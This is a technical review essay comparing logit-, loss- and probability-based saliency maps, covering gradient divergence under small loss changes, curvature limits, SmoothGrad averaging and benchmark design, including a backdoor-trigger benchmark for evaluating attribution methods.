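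The comparison with the diffusion model can't settle the matter either. The right standard would have been an ideal classifier's gradient, but nobody has an ideal classifier, so Srinivas and colleagues used the gradient of the class density instead. By the split, these two gradients differ by grad log p(x), the part on which the two accounts disagree. A close match with the diffusion model could mean that a network ignores unrealistic changes, that it has learned something about the density of images, or both.

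Researchers proposed other explanations before this one. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) report that Tsipras and colleagues suggested robust networks must rely on features that small perturbations don't change, as human vision does. They also report that Etmann and colleagues proved that the gradients of robust linear models tend to align with the input image. Noack and colleagues tested the opposite direction by training networks to imitate another network's saliency maps while keeping gradients small. This made the new networks more robust, so the link seems to work both ways, although the imitated maps came from a network that was already robust.

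Later papers have put the robustness account to practical use. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites it as a reason to use adversarially trained networks to measure distances between images, so that gradual changes to an image stay realistic. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's proof as a reason to guide image generation with a robust classifier. It adds that robust classifiers resist arbitrary changes to their gradients because adversarial training depends on those gradients.

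That is true at most for loss-gradients. Standard adversarial attacks follow the loss-gradient, so adversarial training doesn't stop a function g added to every logit from changing the logit-gradients. A robust classifier may still give better guidance.

### Between classifying and modelling images

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence on the density hypothesis in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained eleven JEMs with the same architecture and data, varying only the balance between learning p(i | x) and p(x). They also rescaled the generative training signal so that a nominal 50/50 mixture weighted both objectives about equally, since the raw signals can differ greatly in strength.

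They then compared the networks' attribution maps with ClickMe, a collection of maps people made by clicking on the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object. Networks trained on a mixture of the two objectives agreed most closely with the ClickMe maps. They also agreed most closely with human vision in five other comparisons, including judgements of gloss and a preference for shape over texture.

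This supports a modest version of Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis, because some training on the density improved the maps of a purely discriminative network. The decline at the generative end is weaker evidence against it. A network trained only on p(x) never learns from the labels, so nothing in its training makes its class logits identify the object that people were asked to recognise. ClickMe also records what helps people, so a network that relies on the grass behind a cow could score poorly even if its map correctly shows that reliance.

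## Why can loss-gradients diverge while the loss values stay the same?

A gradient measures how steeply the loss changes, and a function can be very steep without ever rising or falling far. Loss-gradients depend only on the predictions, so they avoid the problem of shifted logits. But two models can still have very different loss-gradients when their predictions are almost the same, or even when their predictions agree exactly on every image in a data set.

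### A low ripple with steep sides

In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a low, rapid wave to the loss:

new l_i(x) = l_i(x) + ε sin(mx)

Here ε is the height of the wave and m sets how quickly it oscillates. Since x is a list of D features, the formula needs some interpretation. Both of the limits they give hold if the sine acts on m times the sum of the features, which makes the ripple a single number:

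g(x) = ε sin(m(x_1 + ... + x_D))

A sine stays between -1 and 1, so the loss moves by at most ε. Every entry of the gradient changes by

εm cos(m(x_1 + ... + x_D))

so the absolute changes add up to at most mεD, a total known as the L1 norm. Srinivas and Fleuret state this only as an upper limit, but the ripple reaches it wherever the cosine is 1 or -1.

Take a colour photograph 32 pixels on a side, which has 3,072 features, and let ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000. One cycle of the ripple looks like this:

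| m times the sum of the features | Change in the loss | Change in each gradient entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +10 |
| π/2 | +0.001 | 0 |
| π | 0 | -10 |
| 3π/2 | -0.001 | 0 |

The gradient changes most at inputs where the loss doesn't change, and the L1 norm of the change there is 30,720. Doubling m would double this norm without making the ripple any higher, so there is no limit to how far the gradients can diverge.

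Any two functions that stay close in value can still have very different gradients. A corrugated iron sheet can lie within a centimetre of a flat one and still have sides that slope at 45 degrees. Slope is rise divided by horizontal distance, so even a small rise can be steep if the distance is short enough.

This ripple changes every gradient entry by the same amount, so it would make a saliency map uniformly bright. With a weighted sum in place of the plain sum, each entry changes in proportion to its feature's weight. Someone could choose the weights to draw a face or a letter in the map, still without changing the loss by more than ε.

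### Where the losses have to agree

If two models have equal losses throughout a region that extends in every direction around an input, their loss-gradients at that input are equal too, because a gradient depends only on the function's values close to the input.

Two losses can be equal at every point in a dataset and still have different gradients there. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which become multiples of 1/255 when software scales them to run from 0 to 1. If m is 2π × 255 × 6, or about 9,613, the ripple goes through a whole number of cycles for any such image, so the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1. The two losses then agree exactly on every image that such a file can hold, but each gradient entry differs by 9.6.

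If two models have equal losses on a surface of realistic images, their loss-gradients must agree along the surface but can differ in directions that leave it. For example, if a two-pixel image stays realistic only when the first pixel changes, one model's gradient could be (3, 1) and the other's (3, 50). Testing the models on more photographs would not reveal this difference, because it affects the loss only on unrealistic images.

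Agreement on the predicted class constrains the gradients even less. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) shows this for a two-class model that decides by the sign of a score. For any other function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second model that gives every input the same label as the first but whose score has that function's gradient, except in an arbitrarily narrow band around the decision boundary. Outside the band, the second model's score is that function plus a constant, chosen for each region with one label to give the score the right sign. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient.

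Black and colleagues add that models with identical predictions are likely to have similar losses, but their proof doesn't show this. The new model's score can be much closer to zero or much further from it than the old model's, so the two models can have quite different confidence in the same label. If their losses were equal throughout a region, their loss-gradients would be equal there too.

### Putting the ripple in a real classifier

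A softmax classifier can't add an arbitrary ripple g to its losses. The probability of class i is exp(-l_i), where l_i is the loss for that class, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Adding g to every class's loss would multiply the sum of the probabilities by exp(-g), which equals 1 only where g is zero. A loss also can't be negative, so a loss of 0.0004 can't fall by 0.001.

Srinivas and Fleuret don't discuss these constraints, but their point survives if the ripple goes into a logit instead, because any set of logits gives valid probabilities. Adding g to the logit of class i alone changes the loss of that class by about

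-(1 - p_i) g

and the loss of every other class by about p_i · g. It also adds grad g to the contrast, the bracket in the formula for the loss-gradient, so that

new grad l_i = -(1 - p_i) · (contrast + grad g)

where p_i is now the new model's probability.

In the three-pixel example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, adding the ripple to the cat's logit gives the following result at an input where the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1:

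| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the cat's loss-gradient before | 0 | 0.335 | -0.245 |
| Minus the cat's loss-gradient after | 3.35 | 3.68 | 3.10 |

The ripple leaves the probabilities at this input unchanged and changes the cat's loss at nearby inputs by at most about 0.0003. But in the saliency map, pixel A, which has no effect on the original model's prediction, is now almost as bright as B, and C seems to be evidence for the cat.

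The factor 1 - p_i shrinks the ripple and the rest of the loss-gradient by the same proportion, so in a rescaled map the ripple is as prominent when p_i is 0.9999 as when it is 0.6.

Logit-gradients have the same weakness. The ripple changes the cat's logit-gradient from (3, 1, 0) to (13, 11, 10). Logit-gradients also change when the same function of the input is added to every logit, which leaves the loss exactly unchanged. This shift is harder to deal with because the added function can be perfectly smooth, and averaging can remove a ripple but not a smooth shift.

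Few networks contain sine functions, but networks built from ReLUs can produce a zigzag instead, because each ReLU can add a bend where its input crosses zero. A deep network can do this with few ReLUs by repeatedly folding an interval in half. Each fold doubles the number of straight pieces, so twenty folds give more than a million.

### How curvature limits the divergence

A ripple in the loss can be both low and steep only if it curves sharply, so limiting the loss's curvature also limits how steep a low ripple can be.

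Let d be the difference between two losses along a straight line through the input. Suppose d stays between -ε and ε and its second derivative, which measures how quickly its slope changes, stays between -M and M. If the slope at the input is s, then between a distance h before the input and a distance h after it, d rises by at least

2hs - Mh²

It can't rise by more than 2ε, so s is at most ε/h + Mh/2. This limit is smallest when h = √(2ε/M), which gives

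s ≤ √(2εM)

This is Landau's inequality. For the sine ripple along a single pixel, M is εm², or 100,000, so the inequality allows a slope of up to 14.1. The actual maximum is 10.

Actual networks are much less sharply curved than this ripple. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) measured the second derivative of the loss in whichever direction it was largest. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it averaged about 6,062 over the test images. The ripple's second derivative is about 300 million in the direction that changes all 3,072 features equally, roughly 50,000 times as large.

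Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks to have low curvature. They replaced the ReLU with a smooth function whose sharpness the network could learn, penalised that sharpness, and limited how much each layer could amplify its input. Combining these changes with a penalty on the length of the gradient gave the lowest curvature. The last two rows of the table come from applying Landau's inequality to their measurements, using twice the average second derivative because the difference between two losses can curve twice as sharply as either one.

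| | Standard network | Low-curvature network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 77.4 | 77.3 |
| Average length of the loss-gradient | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| Average largest second derivative | 6,062 | 154 |
| Largest possible difference in gradients if losses agree within 0.001 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Largest possible difference in gradients if losses agree within 0.1 | 49 | 7.9 |

These limits are only a rough guide to how close the losses would have to be for the gradients to be similar, since some inputs have far more curvature than average. If two standard networks had losses within 0.1 of each other around an image, their gradients could still differ by two and a half times the length of a typical gradient, so the two saliency maps might have nothing in common. For low-curvature networks with the same gap in losses, the difference would be smaller than a typical gradient.

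Landau's inequality doesn't help with ordinary ReLU networks, because their slopes jump at each bend, where there is no second derivative. A zigzag, for example, has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its bends, however steep its sides are. Srinivas and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation of ReLU in their standard network.

Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the softmax gives the log-probability of a ReLU network non-zero second derivatives, even though the logits are piecewise linear. This makes it possible to study how sensitive the maps are without replacing the ReLUs. However, their theory assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, which isn't true where the logits bend from one linear piece to the next.

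### Averaging away a ripple

When SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies, the steep rises and falls of a rapid ripple cancel. If a ripple depends on one pixel and the noise has width σ, averaging over all possible noise multiplies the ripple by

exp(-m²σ²/2)

With m = 10,000, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 reduces the ripple to about 1 per cent of its height. SmoothGrad's usual noise is hundreds of times wider. If the ripple depends on the sum of many pixels, even less noise is needed to remove it, because the noise in every pixel contributes.

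Averaging also works on ripples of other shapes. If two losses differ by at most ε at every input, the difference between their averaged gradients has a length of at most about 0.8ε/σ. With ε = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, that limit is 0.008. The limit exists because the averaged gradient depends only on the loss values of the noisy copies. It equals the average of each copy's loss multiplied by the noise added to that copy, divided by σ².

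Averaging over SmoothGrad's 50 or so copies only approximates an average over all possible noise. Each copy lands at a more or less random point on the ripple, so a ripple that changes each gradient entry by up to 10 would leave a typical error of about 1 in the average. Reducing this to 0.1 would take around 5,000 copies. The software also has to average the signed gradients, because taking absolute values first would stop the rises and falls from cancelling.

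Smoothing also slightly changes what the map measures. A smoothed map shows how the loss changes on average across noisy copies of the photograph, and the model may process those copies differently from the original.

Integrated Gradients gives weaker protection. Its attributions add up to the change in the output, so a ripple of height 0.001 can change their total by at most 0.002, but individual attributions can still change a lot. Suppose two pixels both rise from 0 to 0.5 along the path, and the ripple depends on the difference between them. That difference stays at zero along the path, so the ripple's slope never reverses. With the numbers above, the ripple adds 5 to one pixel's attribution and subtracts 5 from the other's, leaving the total unchanged.

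### Do trained networks behave this way?

Researchers have deliberately altered networks to produce misleading saliency maps with little change in accuracy, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

Measurements of ordinary networks show fine structure in the loss-gradient. Srinivas and colleagues divide the largest second derivative by the length of the gradient to get a measure of curvature that doesn't depend on the gradient's scale. They prove that, for small changes to the input, the gradient's relative change is at most roughly this measure times the length of the input change. The measure averages 271 for their standard network and 25 for the low-curvature network with a gradient penalty.

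Adding noise of length 0.001 to an image changes a typical feature by only about 0.00002, but the estimate suggests it could change the standard network's gradient by around 27 per cent and the low-curvature network's by 2.5 per cent. Srinivas and colleagues tested this prediction by adding random noise of lengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The measured changes followed the predicted trend, and gradients were about ten times as stable in the low-curvature networks as in the standard network.

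The gradient penalty alone reduced the average largest second derivative from 6,062 to 777, although it doesn't target curvature. Srinivas and colleagues suggest this happens because part of the loss's curvature comes from the softmax and depends on products of logit-gradients, so shrinking the gradients should shrink this part as well.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can make a large difference. Gradient descent can't settle in a valley that is too sharply curved for its learning rate, because each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. For a simple quadratic valley, this happens when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. A large learning rate therefore favours flatter valleys, and they build on this to argue that it also makes saliency maps more stable.

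To test this, they trained networks on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and stopped them at a fixed training loss. They then searched for small changes to each image that rotated its gradient as far as possible. Their measure is 0 if the direction stays the same and 2 if it reverses. Raising the learning rate reduced the average from 0.61 to 0.10 for ResNet-50, or from about 35 degrees to 6. For ViT-B/16, an image transformer, it fell from 0.11 to 0.07, although that network needed a smaller learning rate in its last layer to train stably.

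These networks had similar average training losses but very different gradient behaviour, as one would expect if loss values constrain the gradients only loosely. The comparison isn't exact, because the larger learning rate also raised ResNet-50's validation accuracy from 77 to 83 per cent. The search also penalised changes in the log-probabilities only slightly, so some of the rotation may reflect a real change in the prediction. With random changes instead of a search, the improvement was smaller, from 0.23 to 0.15.

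Mehrpanah and colleagues caution that their theory describes an average trend late in training and may not hold for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. They also compare one network's gradients at nearby inputs, not two networks' gradients at the same input.

Black and colleagues provide evidence about the second kind of difference by comparing gradient maps from networks that differed only in their random starting point or in one training example. On German Credit, a data set for predicting credit risk, networks with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. Across their data sets, combining several networks roughly doubled the agreement on key measures.

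*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained InceptionV3 networks with every saliency method it used. Between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, SmoothGrad maps were among the least alike and Grad-CAM maps were the most alike. SmoothGrad should have reduced the disagreement if fine ripples had caused most of it, so the networks probably differed in broader ways, such as which parts of the image they relied on. Grad-CAM maps may have been more alike partly because they are blurry, and two coarse maps can easily overlap.

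Other retrained networks gave more consistent maps. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained models to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They made ten versions of each model and compared maps from Grad-CAM and two methods that don't use gradients. Maps were typically stable across versions of the same architecture but differed considerably between architectures, even when the architectures predicted the ratings equally well. The stability is less surprising given that they retrained only a few layers on top of a fixed, pretrained image network.

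*Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) also reports consistent Grad-CAM explanations across three training runs of NetTCR-2.2, a model of how immune cells recognise protein fragments. Three runs are too few to show how common such consistency is, and Grad-CAM averages out much of the fine detail where a ripple would appear.

Similar accuracy is a loose standard for comparing networks, because two networks can be right equally often but on different examples. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It fine-tunes 200 copies of a language model with different random seeds, selects copies whose accuracy doesn't differ significantly, and explains only texts to which all the selected copies give the same label. The copies' confidence in that label can still differ. A direct test of the ripple argument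 would compare loss-gradients between networks whose losses nearly agree on each input and on slightly altered versions of it.

### Confident predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that when a model is highly confident, its loss-gradient is near zero, so noise from training could easily dominate it, even if the model is smooth.

Whether noise dominates the loss-gradient depends on where it enters. Random variation in training changes the weights and therefore the logits, so the small factor 1 - p_i shrinks its effect on the loss-gradient as much as it shrinks the rest of the gradient. Noise that enters after the softmax, such as rounding error, doesn't shrink in this way and can dominate.

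The factor 1 - p_i may also explain a result that Srinivas and colleagues left unexplained. Loss-gradients were more than ten times as long on test images as on training images, and second derivatives showed a similar gap, but the ratio between the two hardly changed. Networks are usually more confident on images they have trained on. When a network is nearly certain, its loss-gradient and second derivatives both shrink in proportion to 1 - p_i, so the factor cancels in their ratio.

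When a model is confident, training poorly determines how the competing classes share the remaining probability, and the loss-gradient depends on that split. Suppose one training run gives "cat" a probability of 0.9999, "dog" 0.00007 and "fox" 0.00003, and another run swaps the dog and fox probabilities. The loss for "cat" is 0.0001 in both runs. With the logit-gradients from the original three-pixel example, however, the contrast is (0, 1, -0.7) in the first run and (0, 1, -0.3) in the second, so pixel C is less than half as bright relative to B in the second run. Training does little to correct this difference because the derivatives of the loss with respect to the dog and fox logits are only 0.00007 and 0.00003 in the first run, and the reverse in the second.

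## How much do the maps differ in practice?

Changing the score while keeping the model, input and method fixed often changes the order of the features a good deal. Judging which score gives the better map is harder, because the tests for comparing maps also measure a score, and each test tends to favour maps made from the score it measures.

### One prompt, three rankings

Nguyen measured the difference in the language model OLMoE-1B-7B. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of search queries, in up to 16 tokens each. For each answer token, Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to rank the prompt's tokens by their effect on that token's logit, log-probability (the negative of the loss) and probability. Nguyen compared the rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

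| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

An overlap of 0.60 means the two rankings share three of their top five tokens on average. For comparison, Nguyen also kept the logit but prevented the model's own earlier output from receiving credit. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the original and an overlap of 0.56. So changing the score changes the ranking of prompt tokens about as much as excluding the model's earlier output does.

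The last row looks odd, because log-probability and probability give the same map when the gradient comes from a single input. Integrated Gradients, however, adds up gradients along a path, here from all-zero token vectors to the real prompt. Over any stretch of the path, the attributions add up to the change in the score on that stretch. Suppose the new token's probability is 0.00002 at the start of the path, 0.02 at some point along it and 0.8 at the end:

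| Score | Share of the total rise before the probability reaches 0.02 | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Log-probability | 65% | 35% |

Prompt tokens that matter mainly on the early stretch can therefore dominate the log-probability ranking and hardly affect the probability ranking.

Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. As the input moves along the path, the model can switch abruptly from one sub-network to another, and the gradient doesn't capture the resulting jump in the score. On 60 of the questions, Nguyen compared the sum of the logit's attributions with the change in the logit. The median gap was 121 per cent of the change with 50 steps along the path and 47 per cent with 200. Errors that large could reorder tokens even if both maps used the same score.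 Nguyen does not report how well two rankings from the *same* score agree when, for example, the number of steps changes, so we can't tell how far below 1 numerical error alone would push the correlations.

### Why did the logit do worse on photographs?

In their work on Spectral Integrated Gradients, Kim and colleagues compared maps computed from the logit with maps computed from the probability. They scored the maps with DiffID, which combines two perturbation tests. The first adds pixels to an altered image and the second removes them from the original, both in the order given by the map. DiffID is the first result minus the second, and a higher score is better.

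Using the logit gave worse results in all nine settings, which paired three classifiers with three data sets (ImageNet, pet breeds and flowers). It lowered the DiffID score by an average of 0.1287, from about 0.40, a drop of nearly a third. That drop is larger than the improvement from the new path, since Spectral Integrated Gradients scored only 0.119 higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients when the published results are averaged over the same nine settings.

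Kim and colleagues add that the switch doesn't change the ranking of the methods. This can only be true if the competing methods also score lower with the logit, because otherwise a fall of 0.1287 would put Kim and colleagues' method slightly below ordinary Integrated Gradients.

DiffID probably measures accuracy in these experiments, although Kim and colleagues say its two tests track the model's confidence. If it measured probabilities, the comparison would favour the probability from the start. All 60 of the ImageNet results for adding and removing pixels in their main comparison equal a whole number divided by 4,500, rounded to four decimals. Counting correct classifications of 500 images at nine stages of the test would produce such numbers, and averaging probabilities would not. Fewer than half of all four-digit decimals have this property, so 60 out of 60 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

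Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. A map made from the probability also depends only on the predictions, whereas a logit map includes whatever raises all the logits together. This gives the probability an advantage in this comparison, which is fair if the map is meant to explain why one class won. Kim and colleagues did not test the log-probability or the log-odds.

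The paper attributes the result to saturated logits producing "vanishingly small or unstable gradients". The "vanishingly small" part doesn't fit, because the probability-gradient is the one that shrinks when the probability is close to 0 or 1. If vanishing gradients spoiled a map, the probability-gradient map should have done worse than the logit-gradient map.

The fading may help. Near the black baseline the image contains almost nothing recognisable, so the gradients there may be mostly noise. The probability is usually close to zero there, which shrinks its gradients, while the logit's gradients contribute to the map in full. This would fit the second half of the explanation, since the logit's early gradients could well be unstable even though the logit is not saturated. It also fits Kim and colleagues' observation that gradients along their path stayed small until the image contained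 a recognisable structure. They credit this to the order in which the path adds detail, but a probability near zero would suppress the early gradients on any path.

The logit may have done poorly because it includes the part that all classes share, or because it gives full weight to the gradients from early in the path. Repeating the experiment with the log-odds would show which, because the log-odds removes the shared part but still gives the early gradients full weight. If the log-odds did as well as the probability, the shared part would be the cause, and if it did as badly as the logit, the early gradients would be.

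### Training on the score that the test measures

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss with a logit difference, though for a different task. It ranks a language model's internal components, such as attention heads, by how much the model depends on them. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked components and replaces the activations of the others with those from a second prompt with a different correct answer. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model does better on the original prompt.

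The result is one ranking for a whole task rather than a map of one input, and it takes hundreds or thousands of training steps instead of a single backward pass. Arora and colleagues still establish a link to saliency methods by proving that, after one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average a reweighted form of Integrated Gradients with the mean subtracted. But their results don't show how well a single raw logit would perform, because a logit difference cancels anything the two logits share.

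They trained rankings with several objectives on ten tasks and evaluated them with two metrics. CPR measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains as more components are replaced. Compactness measures how often the right token still scores higher than the wrong one, giving more weight to small sets of components.

| Training objective | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
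| Cross-entropy loss | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Soft accuracy (an S-shaped function of the logit difference) | 1.19 | 0.53 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the logit difference generally seems best on both measures. It beat cross-entropy on CPR in all ten tasks, but CPR measures the logit difference, the same quantity that objective maximises. The advantage disappears on Compactness.

A higher CPR doesn't always mean that a ranking is more faithful. When the surviving share is 1, the remaining components reproduce the full model's logit difference. A ranking can push the share above 1 by keeping components that favour the right answer and dropping those that oppose it. On a set of easy science questions, training on the logit difference gave a CPR of 3.29, compared with 1.17 for cross-entropy. Without that task, the average gap between the two shrinks from 0.41 to 0.22. Arora and colleagues introduced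 Compactness partly because CPR has no upper limit.

The same circularity can affect saliency maps. Setting a pixel with value x_j to zero changes any score S by about

-x_j · ∂S/∂x_j

if the change is small. To make S fall as far as possible by removing ten pixels, we should therefore remove the ten with the largest x_j · ∂S/∂x_j. A map that multiplies the gradient of S by the input ranks the pixels in exactly this order. On a test that measures S, no map made from another score can beat it while the approximation holds. Actual tests often remove large parts of an image, where the approximation fails, so the advantage is only a tendency.

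Nguyen recommends testing a map on the score that it explains, which is a sensible way to check whether the method works. On OLMoE, rankings from Integrated Gradients beat random ones for 91 per cent of the generated tokens when Nguyen removed the top-ranked tokens first, and for 78 per cent when Nguyen revealed them first. But we can't use such a test to choose between the logit and the loss, because each map would be tested on its own score.

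### A planted trigger

One way to reduce the circularity is to give the network's prediction a known cause. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used a backdoor as the cause. They added a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and labelled those images with a target class they had chosen. The network learned to predict the target class whenever the trigger appeared, so a good map for that class should highlight the trigger.

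One measure was the share of the trigger that the top-ranked pixels covered. The other was whether the network still predicted the target class after those pixels were replaced with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. Neither measure compares the size of a logit or a probability.

Whether the logit or the probability scored better depended on the method. Grad-CAM and a related method did better with the probability, while Integrated Gradients and three variants did better with the logit. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a gradient-guided version of Grad-CAM gave mixed results when the pixels were replaced, but their maps covered more of the trigger with the logit. Yang and colleagues show these differences only in charts.

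They then measured how much replacing the pixels changed the logits and, separately, the probabilities. The type of gradient that worked better for each method was the same on both measures. This is good evidence that the differences did not come from testing maps on the same score used to compute them, although it covers one kind of network and one kind of cause.

Path methods did better with the logit, which is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. This may be because the two tests measure different things. A trigger strongly raises the target's logit, so a map of what raises that logit should highlight the trigger. If DiffID measures accuracy, a map scores well by highlighting what separates a class from the classes most easily confused with it, such as one breed of dog from another.

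The treatment of signs could also matter. Yang and colleagues used absolute values for the gradient-based methods. If a poisoned photograph shows a ship, the ship's pixels support "ship" over the target class, so they have negative entries in the target's probability map. Taking absolute values makes those pixels bright, which may push the trigger down the ranking. A logit map gives them less weight if they barely affect the target's logit. This explanation doesn't extend to the path methods, because Yang and colleagues kept the signs there.

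The gap between the two scores narrowed as the number of classes grew, from CIFAR-10 with 10 classes to ImageNet with 1,000. Yang and colleagues think this happens because the softmax spreads probability more evenly over more classes. This explanation could hold if the competitors' probability is spread thinly, because an average over hundreds of unrelated logit-gradients tends towards zero, which leaves the contrast close to the plain logit-gradient. But a network with 1,000 classes can still assign most of the remaining probability to one or two competitors. The data sets also differ in image size and content, which could also have affected the gap.

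They report that Grad-CAM did worse with Wang and Wang's contrast between classes than with the probability, a result that needs checking. If they used the version that weights competitors by probability, the two maps should rank the pixels identically, because at a single input the gradients differ only by a positive factor. Rounding could make the rankings differ when the network is almost certain, as it is when a backdoor attack succeeds, but a different definition of the contrast would be a simpler explanation.

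### Problems that changing the score does not solve

Some faults appear in both logit and loss maps. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. If a ranking is good, the highest-ranked pixels should give much better accuracy. They did when the rankings came from adversarially trained networks, but often not when they came from ordinary ones. In another experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and an uninformative pattern, and the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both.

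They found that gradients of both the logit and the loss could highlight irrelevant features. The loss-gradient doesn't contain the part shared by all the logits, so that part can't be the whole explanation. The loss depends only on the predictions, so a bright pattern in a loss map means small changes there affect the predicted probabilities, even when the pattern contains no information about the digit.

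Kim, Seo and Jeon studied the quality of loss-gradients in 2019. They found that adversarial training made these gradients visually clearer and, according to quantitative tests, more meaningful, but that networks with better gradients tended to be less accurate. They compared ways of training a network, so their results don't show whether the loss-gradient or the logit-gradient explains a given network better.

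### Can the true label leak into the ranking?

Perturbation tests of loss maps can also mislead because a loss-gradient needs a label. If that label is the true class, the map's ranking of pixels contains information that the network doesn't have. When removing the pixels that a signed loss map marks as counting most against the label raises the network's accuracy above its level on the intact images, the gain may therefore come from that information, even if the pixels weren't confusing the network.

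The invented three-pixel classifier shows how this can raise accuracy. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, so the network wrongly predicts "cat". Pixel B raises only the cat's logit, pixel C raises only the dog's, and both have a value of 1.5. With the sign flipped so that positive entries favour the label, we remove the lowest-ranked pixel by setting it to zero:

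| Label in the loss | Lowest-ranked pixel | Logits after removal (cat, dog, fox) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (true class) | B, at -0.665 | 0.5, 1, 0 | Dog |
| Cat (predicted class) | C, at -0.245 | 2, -0.5, 0 | Cat |

Ranking the pixels using the true label identifies the pixel responsible for the mistake, and removing that pixel corrects the prediction. If the predicted label is used instead, removing the lowest-ranked pixel makes the network more confident in its mistake.

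A few corrections of this kind can noticeably raise the accuracy of a good network. Suppose it classifies 9,900 of 10,000 images correctly. The true and predicted labels differ only for the other 100 images, and only those can be corrected. If removing pixels chosen using the true label corrects 60 more images than it makes the network misclassify, accuracy rises from 99 to 99.6 per cent.

The experimenter can check for leakage by repeating the test with the predicted label instead of the true one. For small changes, removing pixels that count against the predicted class should only strengthen the prediction, so accuracy should stay near 99 per cent. If accuracy still rose to 99.6 per cent, the ranking would be useful even without the true label.

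Leakage can spread further if the experimenter trains a new network on the altered images. The position of the gaps then depends on the true label in every image, and the new network can learn to recognise the class from the shape of the gaps. Yang and colleagues discuss this problem for perturbation tests in general and argue that their own benchmark largely avoids it because it fills the gaps with pixels from the clean image, which contain no additional information about the target class.

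A logit map for the true class leaks the label in the same way as a loss map. Using the loss only makes the mistake easier, because training code already supplies the true label.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would change only the score and keep the network, images, attribution method, treatment of signs and way of removing pixels the same. Every map would explain the predicted class, so that the true label couldn't leak in. For path methods, the baseline, path and number of steps would also have to match. The experimenter would need to compute each map at least twice, with different noise or different numbers of steps, because a correlation such as 0.57 is hard to interpret without knowing how much two maps from the same score differ.

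It would also help to start with plain gradients at a single input, where the probability, the loss and the log-odds must give the same ranking once their signs match. Any difference between the rankings there means the calculation has an error. A difference that appears only with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad must then come from how each score weights the inputs being averaged over.

The experimenter should test every map on every score, including the one whose gradient produced it. If the logit map does better when the test measures logits and the probability map does better when it measures probabilities, the results don't show that either is better in general. Doing better on both tests would be stronger evidence that a map is.

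Removing pixels can lower a probability by at most 1 but can lower a log-probability without limit, so a few photographs can dominate the average drop in log-probability. Comparing the maps on each photograph and counting how often each map does better would avoid this.

At least one measure, such as the share of a planted trigger that a map covers, should involve none of the competing scores. Kim and colleagues also checked how well their probability maps matched the outline and bounding box of the object in each photograph, but they report the logit version only on DiffID. Running the logit version through those checks would take little extra work, but a network may rely on the background, and a faithful map should then fall partly outside the box.
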